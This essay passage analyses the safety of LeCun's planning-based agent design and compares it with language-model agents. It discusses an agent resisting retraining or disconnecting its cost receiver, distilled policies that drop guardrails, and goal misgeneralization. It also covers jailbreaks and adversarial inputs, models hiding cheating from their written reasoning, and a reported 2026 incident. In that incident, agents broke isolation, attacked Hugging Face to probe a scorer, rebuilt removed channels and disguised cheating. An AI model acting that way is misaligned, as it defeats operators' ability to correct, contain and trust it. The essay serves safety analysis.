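The agent may also have a reason to protect its world model. Everitt and colleagues consider reward functions that, like LeCun's costs, depend on the agent's beliefs rather than its raw observations. Under such a function, a self-driving car gains nothing by exploiting a GPS fault to appear at its destination, because its costs depend on where it believes it is. But retraining can change how the model encodes a belief, and a frozen cost function would then score that belief incorrectly, as with the hot pan in the kitchen. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist retraining, even if the engineers only want to repair its perception and leave the guardrails unchanged.

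### New costs at every step

A defender of LeCun's design can reply that correction is easy because the agent keeps replanning. Operators can replace a cost at any moment, and the next plan will use the new cost without retraining. This is probably enough for a robot with a short planning horizon and no model of its own maintenance. But owners would need access to the intrinsic cost, so the ban on outside modification would have to be dropped or exempt them. The agent would also have to replan often. LeWM's planner finishes each plan before taking a new observation, so it would follow the old costs until the current plan ended.

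Because the agent replans, it will use a new cost once it arrives, but until then it acts on the old costs. If it replans every second and an update is five minutes away, it will make 300 plans before the update arrives, and any of them could include disconnecting the receiver. Whether a plan includes this step depends on the forecasts and costs described above. If the agent succeeds even once, the operators can no longer send new costs.

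Even a successful update doesn't take effect everywhere at once. Machines the agent has already started may keep going. The critic still forecasts the old intrinsic cost until it has trained on enough experience of the new one, so at first a new guardrail affects only harms that occur within the steps the planner simulates. Reactive policies that the agent trained under the old costs act without computing any costs, so they will behave as before.

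## What is lost when planning is distilled into a reactive policy

Planning is slow, and LeCun's agent can plan only one task at a time, so a robot that planned each footstep couldn't also plan its answer to the person walking beside it. LeCun would therefore have the agent work out a skill by planning, then train a policy network to reproduce the planned actions in a single pass. The agent can have many such policies, each for its own set of tasks, and run several at once.

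### How a plan becomes a habit

The agent first plans as usual and obtains a sequence of optimized actions, ǎ[0], ǎ[1] and so on. For each state s[t] along the way, training then adjusts the policy A to reduce

D(ǎ[t], A(s[t]))

where D measures how far the policy's action is from the planner's. LeCun leaves the choice of D open. For steering angles it could be the squared difference. In his slides of April 2022, LeCun called this "compiling" deliberate planning into a reactive policy. The word promises a little too much, because a correct compiler preserves everything a program does, while training only brings the policy's actions close to the planner's.

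LeCun describes two uses for the trained policy that differ greatly in safety. In one, the policy supplies a starting point for planning. It picks an action, the world model predicts the next state, the policy picks another action for that state, and the planner then improves the whole sequence. Guardrail costs still apply to every predicted state, so a bad sequence from the policy can do no worse than start the search in a poor place. This use may not save much time, though. *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier attempts to start a conventional MPC solver from a network's output. Some roughly halved the computing time for linear systems, but in one set of nonlinear examples the average time went up.

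The policy's action can also go straight to the motors. The agent then chooses the action without consulting the world model or the cost, so no guardrail can reject it. The cost module still scores the present state and stores the result in memory, but if the robot brushes past somebody, the guardrail cost rises only after it has happened. LeCun's diagram also lets the world model predict one step ahead in this mode. The agent uses that prediction to correct the model afterwards, but the paper doesn't describe using it to stop a bad action.

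In his Brown slides, LeCun objects that LLM-based agents have "no way to imagine the effect of actions", and a distilled policy has the same limitation. The slides don't mention compiling plans into policies, so it is unclear how important distillation now is to his approach.

### Agreement on average

Training lowers the average of D over the states in the data, but a guardrail may change the planner's action in very few of them. If it does so in one state out of 10,000, a policy that ignores the guardrail can agree with the planner 99.99% of the time and still violate the guardrail in every state where it should change the action. At ten decisions per second, a robot would reach such a state about every 17 minutes.

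A real policy would probably learn something from the rare states, but they contribute little to the loss. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, points out that plain imitation disregards the costs and structure of the control problem. A two-degree steering error adds as much to the loss on an empty road as it does beside a cyclist. The survey describes an alternative in which the policy learns from the planner's estimate of each action's cost, so the error beside the cyclist counts for more. This brings the guardrail into training, but the agent still doesn't check it before acting.

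Averaging can also turn two safe actions into a dangerous one. Suppose a person stands in the robot's path, and the planner passes one metre to the left in half of the recorded episodes and one metre to the right in the other half. If D is the squared difference and the policy outputs a single number a, its average loss is

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

which is lowest at a = 0, straight into the person. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026) lists such conflicting demonstrations among the known difficulties of imitating MPC. A policy that outputs probabilities can avoid this by choosing one side or the other.

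### Errors that lead to further errors

A policy's actions determine which states it encounters next. If the planner always kept the robot a metre from the wall, the recordings of the planner contain no example of what to do at 20 centimetres. A small mistake takes the robot closer to the wall, where the policy has fewer training examples and is more likely to make another mistake.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose that, in the states the expert visits, the policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by at most

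T² · ε

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the worst-case extra cost, T²ε, is 10. If errors didn't compound, it would be at most Tε, or 0.1. The square appears because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, and after it may incur the full cost at every remaining step. A policy that recovers well will do much better.

The following year, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The policy controls the robot, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. Training adds these examples to the data, and the process repeats. The policy thus learns what to do in the states that its own mistakes lead to. The bound becomes roughly

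u · T · ε

where ε is now the error rate in the states the policy itself visits, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the expert's later cost. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 1, the example gives 0.1 again.

DAgger suits LeCun's agent well because the expert is a planner rather than a human, so it can label thousands of states, and the policy can make its mistakes in a simulator. But if a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to T² · ε. DAgger can teach a robot to steer back when it drifts towards a wall, but not to recover from a fall down the stairs, so the policy has to avoid that kind of harm the first time.

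### The purpose a policy picks up

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent remains skilful in a new situation but pursues something its designers didn't intend. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end, still dodging the obstacles competently. The reward had been correct throughout, but in the training levels "get the coin" and "go right" required the same actions. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

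Those agents learned from rewards, but distillation leaves the same ambiguity. Suppose a warehouse robot has a guardrail against coming within a metre of a person, and everyone in the warehouse wears an orange vest. The planner's actions fit both "avoid people" and "avoid orange vests", so a policy trained to copy them could learn either rule. When a visitor arrives in a grey coat, the planner goes around her, provided that its model represents her as a person, but the policy may not. Engineers can't look up which rule the policy follows in a cost function, as they could with the planner, so they have to find out by testing.

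In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the agents kept collecting more than they could use. A policy could similarly learn to hoard battery charge by copying a planner in a building with too few chargers. The planner would stop hoarding once chargers were easy to find according to its model, but the policy might continue because it had only copied the hoarding.

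A distilled policy also doesn't adjust automatically when its objective changes. If the owner of a delivery robot widens its guardrail from 1 metre to 1.5, a policy trained with the old guardrail keeps passing people at 1 metre. Designers could reduce this problem by giving the policy the required distance as an input and training it on many distances. The policy could then follow a new setting of an old guardrail, but not a guardrail that nobody had thought of when it was trained.

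### A controller with a guarantee

Control engineers have trained networks to imitate model predictive control (MPC) since the 1990s, usually for systems whose equations they know. They can replace the planner without losing anything in one special case, when the system and its limits are linear and the cost is a convex quadratic. The best action is then a piecewise linear function of the state, so engineers can compute all the pieces in advance and have the controller look up the right one. Large systems have far too many pieces for this, so engineers use networks instead, but plain imitation doesn't guarantee that the limits will hold.

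Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, showed how to recover a weaker guarantee. They designed an MPC controller for a simulated chemical reactor whose state consists of a temperature and a concentration. They tightened the controller's limits so that the reactor would stay within its true limits even if the coolant flow were wrong at every step by up to 0.0051, about a quarter of one percent of the flow's range. They then trained a small network on 1.6 million of the controller's decisions.

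To test the network, they simulated 34,980 runs from random starting states. In 99.87% of them, the network stayed within the permitted error all the way. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far such a sample is likely to be from the truth. Here the margin is

√(ln(2 / 0.01) / (2 × 34,980)) ≈ 0.0087

so, with 99% confidence, the network keeps the reactor stable and within its limits from at least 99% of starting states. It takes 3 milliseconds to choose an action, compared with 0.71 seconds for the original controller. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), a review, describes several later methods that rely on the same inequality.

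This guarantee adds no computation at run time, but the whole procedure took about 500 hours on an ordinary computer and still allows failure from one starting state in a hundred. To guarantee success from 99.999% of starting states in the same way, Hertneck and colleagues would need about 26 billion runs without a failure. A sharper formula, which applies when no run fails, reduces this to about 460,000. The guarantee also assumes that the equations describe the real reactor and that future starting states come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

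Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, use a bound on how steeply the network's output can change to decide how densely to sample the planner. The reasoning behind such bounds is simple. If the network is off by at most e at every sampled state, no state is further than r from a sample, and the outputs of the planner and the network change by at most P and N per unit of distance, then the error anywhere is at most

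e + (P + N) · r

The difficulty is the number of samples. Hertneck and colleagues' grid had 1,600 values for each of two variables. A third variable at the same spacing would increase the grid from 2.6 million points to about 4 billion. Even ten values for each of the 192 numbers in a LeWM vector would give 10¹⁹² points. Guardrails add to the difficulty because they can make a planner switch suddenly from passing on the left to passing on the right, and such a planner has no finite P.

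Formal verification replaces samples with a proof. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues applied it to networks of 300 neurons each that replaced a large table of precomputed manoeuvres for avoiding collisions between aircraft. They proved some properties and found counterexamples to others, and some checks timed out. Verification tools have improved since, but a proof also needs a precise description of the dangerous inputs. "Another aircraft within a given distance" is easy to state when distance is one of the inputs, but nobody knows which region of LeWM's latent space corresponds to "a person is close".

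### Training on the states that matter

Designers can also give the policy more examples of states where guardrails change the planner's action. If such a state comes up once in 10,000 decisions and each plan takes 0.7 seconds, waiting for 1,000 of them takes about 81 days of planning. If designers can set up the states in a simulator, for instance by placing a person in the robot's path, planning for all 1,000 takes about 12 minutes. They could also have the agent plan twice, with and without the guardrails, and keep the states where the plans differ, which would find cases they didn't think of. This doubles planning time during data collection but adds no time when the policy runs. The comparison only finds hazards that a guardrail already covers.

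The training itself can put more weight on safety. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) alternated ordinary imitation steps with blocks of steps that pulled the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones. In a simulated car race, plain imitation broke a limit in 15% of episodes, compared with 1% for their method, and laps were equally fast. Adding a penalty for violations to the imitation loss, even with the best penalty weight, led to violations in about six times as many episodes as their method.

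Cao and Borrelli prove that, under certain conditions, the actions become safe in the training states, but they report that these conditions didn't hold in the race. The improvement came from the data the car collected during training. One difficulty is that all states share the same network weights, so correcting the action in one state also shifts it in others. The final policy runs at full speed with no filter, but training is slower.

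If a safety filter guards the policy during training, the policy may look safe only because the filter keeps correcting it. The safety guarantee covers the policy and filter together, so designers who remove the filter to save time lose it.

### Learned planners that keep the world model

Several groups have recently tried to speed up planning with LeWM. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, removed the search. Their network, GC-IDM, takes the current latent state, the goal and the number of steps left, and outputs an action. It isn't strictly distilled, because it learned from the actions in LeWM's training recordings rather than from a planner, but at run time it works the same way as a distilled policy.

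| Task | Search with LeWM | GC-IDM |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Push-T | 82.5% | 84.2% |
| Cube | 67.0% | 98.7% |
| Two-jointed arm | 70.3% | 99.7% |

The network was also more than 100 times faster per decision. These results favour reactive policies more than one would expect from the theory. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the network can correct each small error before it grows because it receives a fresh observation after every action, whereas the planner executed 25 actions between observations. A policy that never searches also cannot exploit errors in the world model while it acts, though one distilled from a planner could copy exploits the planner found.

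None of the tasks had a guardrail, and the network has no place for one because it never predicts or scores the result of an action. In the two-room task, the network's outputs accounted for only about 20% of the variation in the recorded actions, yet it always reached the goal because moving in roughly the right direction was enough. Roughly the right direction is often not enough to satisfy a guardrail. Nguyen and colleagues leave tasks with more irreversible steps to future work.

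Other groups kept the world model and made the search more efficient. Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, trained a network to propose a plan and correct it three times using the predicted result. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, describe RP1, which makes similar corrections but receives only the current plan, a critic's score for the plan's predicted final state and the gradient of that score. In *LeFlow* (2026), a network generates whole paths through the latent space, and the world model then checks where the corresponding actions would lead.

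| Controller | World-model steps per plan | Predicts the result before acting |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM's usual search | 45,000 | Yes |
| RP1 | 45 | Yes |
| LePlanner | 20 | Yes |
| GC-IDM | 0 | No |

LePlanner ran 3 to 49 times faster than search, and RP1 up to 67 times faster, so most of the speedup doesn't require giving up prediction. Designers could score LePlanner's final plan with a guardrail cost, using little extra computation, and reject it if it failed. RP1 might even respond to a changed cost without retraining, because it learned how to improve a plan from scores and gradients, not which actions to take. This is untested, and Sommer and Schilling do retrain it for every new world model and critic. RP1's critic also scores only the final state, so it would miss a collision on the way.

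LePlanner's developers found that a controller trained to reach its goal at the end of its plan may never reach it, because each new plan moves the deadline back. Bansal and colleagues fixed this by rewarding early arrival. The same effect may occur in ordinary search, which succeeded on Push-T 90% of the time when it carried out five blocks of actions before replanning, but 34% of the time when it replanned after every block.

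### Checking the policy's plan

For systems with known equations, Hose and colleagues obtained a firm guarantee from a similar check. Their network outputs a sequence of actions, and the controller simulates it once to see whether the system stays within its limits and ends in a region known to be safe. If the sequence passes and does at least as well as the fallback on the control objective, the controller uses it. Otherwise it uses the fallback, which is the rest of the last approved sequence followed by a simple controller that keeps the system in the safe region. If the first sequence is safe and the equations are exact, the system never leaves its limits, however bad the network is. Without the check, the same networks broke these limits in both test problems.

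The method was still 10 to 10,000 times faster than solving the full planning problem. With LeWM, simulating one five-step plan would take 5 model steps instead of 45,000. The agent would at least apply its guardrails before acting, but the guarantee would not carry over, because LeWM's predictions aren't exact and nobody has identified a region of its latent space where the agent is certain to stay safe.

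A safety filter that checks single actions needs even less computation. LeCun's diagram already contains most of the parts, since the agent could make its optional one-step prediction before acting and score the result. One step gives little warning, so the filter would also need a learned estimate of whether harm has become unavoidable. The filter would also occupy the agent's only world model, so policies running in parallel would have to be checked one at a time. Cao and Borrelli point out that if the policy is often unsafe, frequent corrections can push the robot far from its intended behavior.

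### When to return to planning

People drive mostly by habit and start paying attention when a ball rolls into the street. Their habits are reasonably safe because something usually alerts them in time. LeCun's agent could work the same way, but his paper gives no rule for when the agent should stop relying on a policy and plan again.

On average, returning to planning adds little time. With the reactor's figures of 3 milliseconds for the network and 710 for the planner, an agent that plans in 1% of states needs about 10 milliseconds per decision, and one that plans in 10% needs 74. But the slowest decisions still take over 700 milliseconds, and they come when something unusual has just happened. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 10 metres in that time. The agent would need a safe way to wait, such as braking, and a trigger that activates early.

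A common trigger for returning to planning is disagreement among several policies trained on the same data. But these policies can share an error, just as an ensemble of world models can. If every policy in the warehouse had learned to avoid orange vests, all of them would walk into the visitor in the grey coat, and there would be no disagreement to trigger planning. Designers could instead have the agent plan whenever a state looks unlike the training data, but a new coat changes the image only slightly, and a threshold low enough to catch it would probably make the agent plan most of the time. A trigger based on the predicted guardrail cost would detect the visitor if the world model represents her, but it requires one model step per decision.

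After its cost function changes, the agent could plan until it has retrained its policies. For the reactor, that could mean about three weeks of planning at less than a two-hundredth of the policy's speed, though using more computers could shorten the wait. GC-IDM retrains in about 20 minutes, but it learns from recorded actions, so retraining it on the old recordings would reproduce the old behaviour. Someone would first have to record new actions chosen under the new cost function.

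## Control compared with language-model agents

Like a language model, a distilled policy acts without first computing a cost, so LeCun's contrast with language models applies only while his agent is planning. The closest rival to his agent is a language-model agent, which runs a language model in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. LeCun still considered language models "intrinsically unsafe" in a May 2026 podcast, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on what comes after LLMs*.

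| Question | Planner of LeCun's type | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the objective? | In cost functions separate from the world model, including a learned critic | Partly in a written prompt, mostly spread through the trained weights |
| Can an operator read it? | The formula and weights of the costs, but not the learned parts | The prompt, but not the trained weights |
| Can an operator change it? | Yes, between plans, if the design gives owners access | The prompt at once, trained habits only through more training |
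| Can a user's input override it? | Not by giving orders, but perhaps by misleading perception or a cost reader | Yes, with wording that safety training didn't cover |
| Can people inspect the reasoning before an action? | Only as numbers: predicted states and their costs | As text, which may leave things out |
| How much has it been used? | In research experiments | By hundreds of millions of people |

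### Finding the fault after an accident

Even Byrnes values the separation of world model and critic, which would help engineers trace faults. Suppose the delivery robot passes 0.2 metres from someone, a distance at which its guardrail cost should be 0.8. Engineers can look up the guardrail cost that the planner had predicted for that moment. If it was 0.8, the guardrail's weight was too low. If it was zero, they can encode the camera image from the near miss and compute the guardrail cost from the encoded state. A result of 0.8 means the world model predicted the wrong state, and a result of zero means the encoder or the cost reader missed the person.

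Each of these faults needs a different repair. If a language model had been controlling the robot, its developers could read any text it produced before acting, but they would have trouble separating its predictions from its preferences, and further training would probably change both.

In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, Vendrov (2022) expected interpretability to become "much easier" because the agent plans explicitly with a model that only makes predictions. Operators could check a plan for catastrophic states before the agent carried it out. A powerful enough agent might learn to predict the check and get around it, but Vendrov thought the defenders would still have a big advantage.

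This depends on each module performing only its intended function. Vendrov warned that if developers train the whole system together, the world model or the configurator could learn policies of its own. He thought some joint training was likely, since the configurator has to learn how to adjust the other modules. Byrnes was moderately optimistic that a world model could remain just a world model. The planners built so far have no configurator, so they don't resolve the question.

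### Can an input get past a run-time cost?

LeCun's point that fine-tuning never covers the long tail of questions matters more when people look for the gaps with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to ignore its safety training. A position paper by David Williams-King and coauthors, listed by the AI institute Mila, compares safety fine-tuning to the cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. LeCun's alternative is a guardrail cost, which remains part of the total cost the system minimizes however the user words the request.

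LeCun is right that fixed guardrails block simple persuasion. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the text of any web page it opens in one stream, and it has to learn from training which of them to obey. A planner with fixed guardrails would treat a sign reading "safety rules suspended" as an object in the scene. The protection weakens if a learned module interprets requests and adjusts the guardrails, as the configurator does in the 2022 design. A user who passed off another task as cooking might get the configurator to lower the penalty for using dangerous tools.

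An input can also change what the guardrail measures without removing it. Image classifiers have this weakness. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign and caused a classifier to label it as a speed limit sign. Lecture notes from MIT treat jailbreaks as the generative-model equivalent of these adversarial examples, and fine-tuning and filters as the equivalent of the defences against them.

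A simplified calculation shows why small changes can have large effects. Suppose a guardrail reads danger directly from an image of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, multiplying each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. If every number changes by 0.005, which is barely visible, and every change lowers the total, the danger score falls by

150,528 × 0.01 × 0.005 ≈ 7.5

If the changes are equally small but random in direction, they mostly cancel, and the typical effect is only

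√150,528 × 0.01 × 0.005 ≈ 0.02

Tests with ordinary camera noise would therefore make the guardrail look very stable. Real networks aren't linear, but in 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

Researchers have tried for years to make classifiers resist deliberately misleading inputs, but new defences have often been followed by new attacks that defeat them. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently proposed defences and completely broke six. Nobody appears to have tried such inputs on a JEPA planner with a guardrail cost. An attack might be harder there because the encoder could discard the misleading detail and a moving robot gets a new view at every step. But some of these planners use published encoders such as DINOv2, so an attacker could use their own copy to prepare the input. LeCun's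 preference for open models would make that easier.

Where a system is deployed also affects who can attack it. Anyone with an internet connection can try thousands of wordings on a chatbot, while someone who wants to mislead a factory robot has to put something in front of its camera. An assistant that plans in latent space but reads its owner's email would not have the robot's protection, because that protection comes from the factory setting rather than the architecture.

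Language models don't have to rely on fine-tuning alone either. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what AI systems are able to do, combines limits on training data, changes to training and external guardrails that act while the system runs. Anthropic tested such external guardrails in 2025, using separate classifiers to screen a model's inputs and outputs. The classifiers reduced the success rate of a large set of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

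A filter on a language model's output can only block an answer, whereas a guardrail cost also helps the planner look for a better one. But whether the cost resists a determined attacker depends on the learned component that interprets the predicted state, just as the filter depends on its classifiers. The claim that a run-time cost cannot be bypassed is true of the step that adds up the costs, but an attacker can target the learned component instead.

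### Plans that nobody can read

In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says an intelligent system should search for answers in "an abstract continuous representation space" and not in language. He thinks people reason this way too. The drawback for safety is that the plan contains no words for an operator to read.

A five-step plan in LeWM contains 960 numbers besides the actions. In V-JEPA 2, a single predicted state contains about 360,000. Wang and colleagues contrast these numerical predictions with those of world models that generate video, which people can look at directly. Designers could train a separate network to turn latent states into pictures, but in the maze experiment where the encoder omitted the block, the picture would have either lacked the block or shown it in a guessed position.

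Commenters on Vendrov's post doubted that he had found much advantage. One called the architecture "a big old pile of vectors" whose cost function might mean little in the model's own terms. Byrnes suggested a more pessimistic version of Vendrov's claim, in which interpretability looks extremely hard or even impossible for this architecture, but worse for other approaches. Vendrov replied that people would at least know that the agent acted because it predicted a particular low-cost state, even if that state was hard to decode.

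In 2022, objective-driven architectures were compared mostly with networks that map observations to actions and leave no record of their reasoning. Many language models now write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. This is a large advantage because a reader may notice a danger that nobody had thought to look for, whereas a guardrail cost covers only the harms its designers chose to measure.

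A language model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how it reached its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. The same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

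The planner chooses its actions by the costs of the states it predicts, so a latent plan can't mislead operators about the basis for those actions in quite the way a language-model agent's text can. But operators can read the text, and they mostly can't read the numbers in a latent plan. For a robot arm with a few well-tested readers for those numbers, the latent plan is probably better. For an agent that sends messages and spends money, it is hard to see how operators could do without the text.

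### Two readings of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on a cybersecurity benchmark whose tasks involve breaking into test software. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had found a way to produce the right answers within hours, but believed that an automatic scorer would also check their methods. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, and agents joined it although they recognised it was outside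 their assigned tasks.

LeCun played down the incident in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and called such incidents "totally preventable".

If he is right, the incident is a reason to doubt that the obedience to objectives he promises from his own agents would make them safe. An obedient planner told to get a passing score could have the same reason to investigate the scorer. Only a guardrail or a better sandbox would stop it, and the guardrail would have to recognise when a computer belongs to somebody else.

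His reading also requires a loose sense of "asked", since METR found that the agents knew the attack was out of scope. They seem to have pursued what training had rewarded rather than keeping to their instructions. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, which also interprets the attack as obedience, reports that training had reinforced the hacking and cooperation. When engineers removed the agents' communication channels before the tests, the agents rebuilt them.

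This suggests an advantage for explicit objectives. Operators can write a planner's instructions into the function it minimizes, which leaves less room for a gap between its instructions and its objective. The planner also doesn't have to guess how it will be scored. The agents did guess, and wrongly: METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to defeat. With a planner, operators could at least have read the written part of the objective before the test began.

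According to METR, the underlying problem was that agents pursued the measure of success at the expense of the assigned work. A planner can do the same. If its task cost is low whenever the scorer reports a pass, it can achieve a low cost by tampering with the scorer. Writing the objective down helps only if it describes the work itself, which is much harder to do for most office jobs than for moving a cup.

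Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning already have this specification problem, so it isn't unique to LeCun's design. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary of an earlier METR report, reports that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. It attributes the cheating to training that rewards results over honest effort. The summary is a weak source for the exact number, but its explanation fits what METR found in July.

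The incident also showed one strength of language models. According to Social Europe, a minority of the agents refused to take part, calling the attack unethical and outside their task. To refuse, a planner would have needed a guardrail that covered the situation. If its designers had forgotten to penalize attacks on outside computers, the rest of its objective might not have penalized joining in.

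The investigators could study motives because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, though they often tried to disguise their cheating from the scorer. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false command outputs that agents had produced while testing a way to disguise it. In a thread archived by The Code, an investigator warns that overseeing AI systems looks likely to get harder. A planner's log of the same attack would show which cost term the planner expected the attack to lower and by how much. Finding out why it expected this would require decoding the predicted states.

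### How much testing each has had

Many people have tried to break language-model agents in public use, and developers have learned about many failures as a result. JEPA planners have no comparable record of failures, but only because hardly anyone outside research has used them. Even heavy use doesn't guarantee that developers notice a problem promptly. According to Social Europe, the behaviour behind the July attack went undiscovered for more than two months and was then found largely by accident.

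Vendrov expected work on the safety of LeCun's design to resemble work on self-driving cars. Engineers can understand and debug each part of such a car separately, but they need enormous amounts of testing to learn how the parts interact in traffic. He cited a rule of thumb that each additional "nine" of reliability costs ten times as much. Going from 99% to 99.999% would then cost a thousand times as much, and a company in a hurry might not pay for it. He therefore thought safety would depend less on the agent's architecture than on how much power its owners gave it, how long they let it plan and how carefully they checked the plans.
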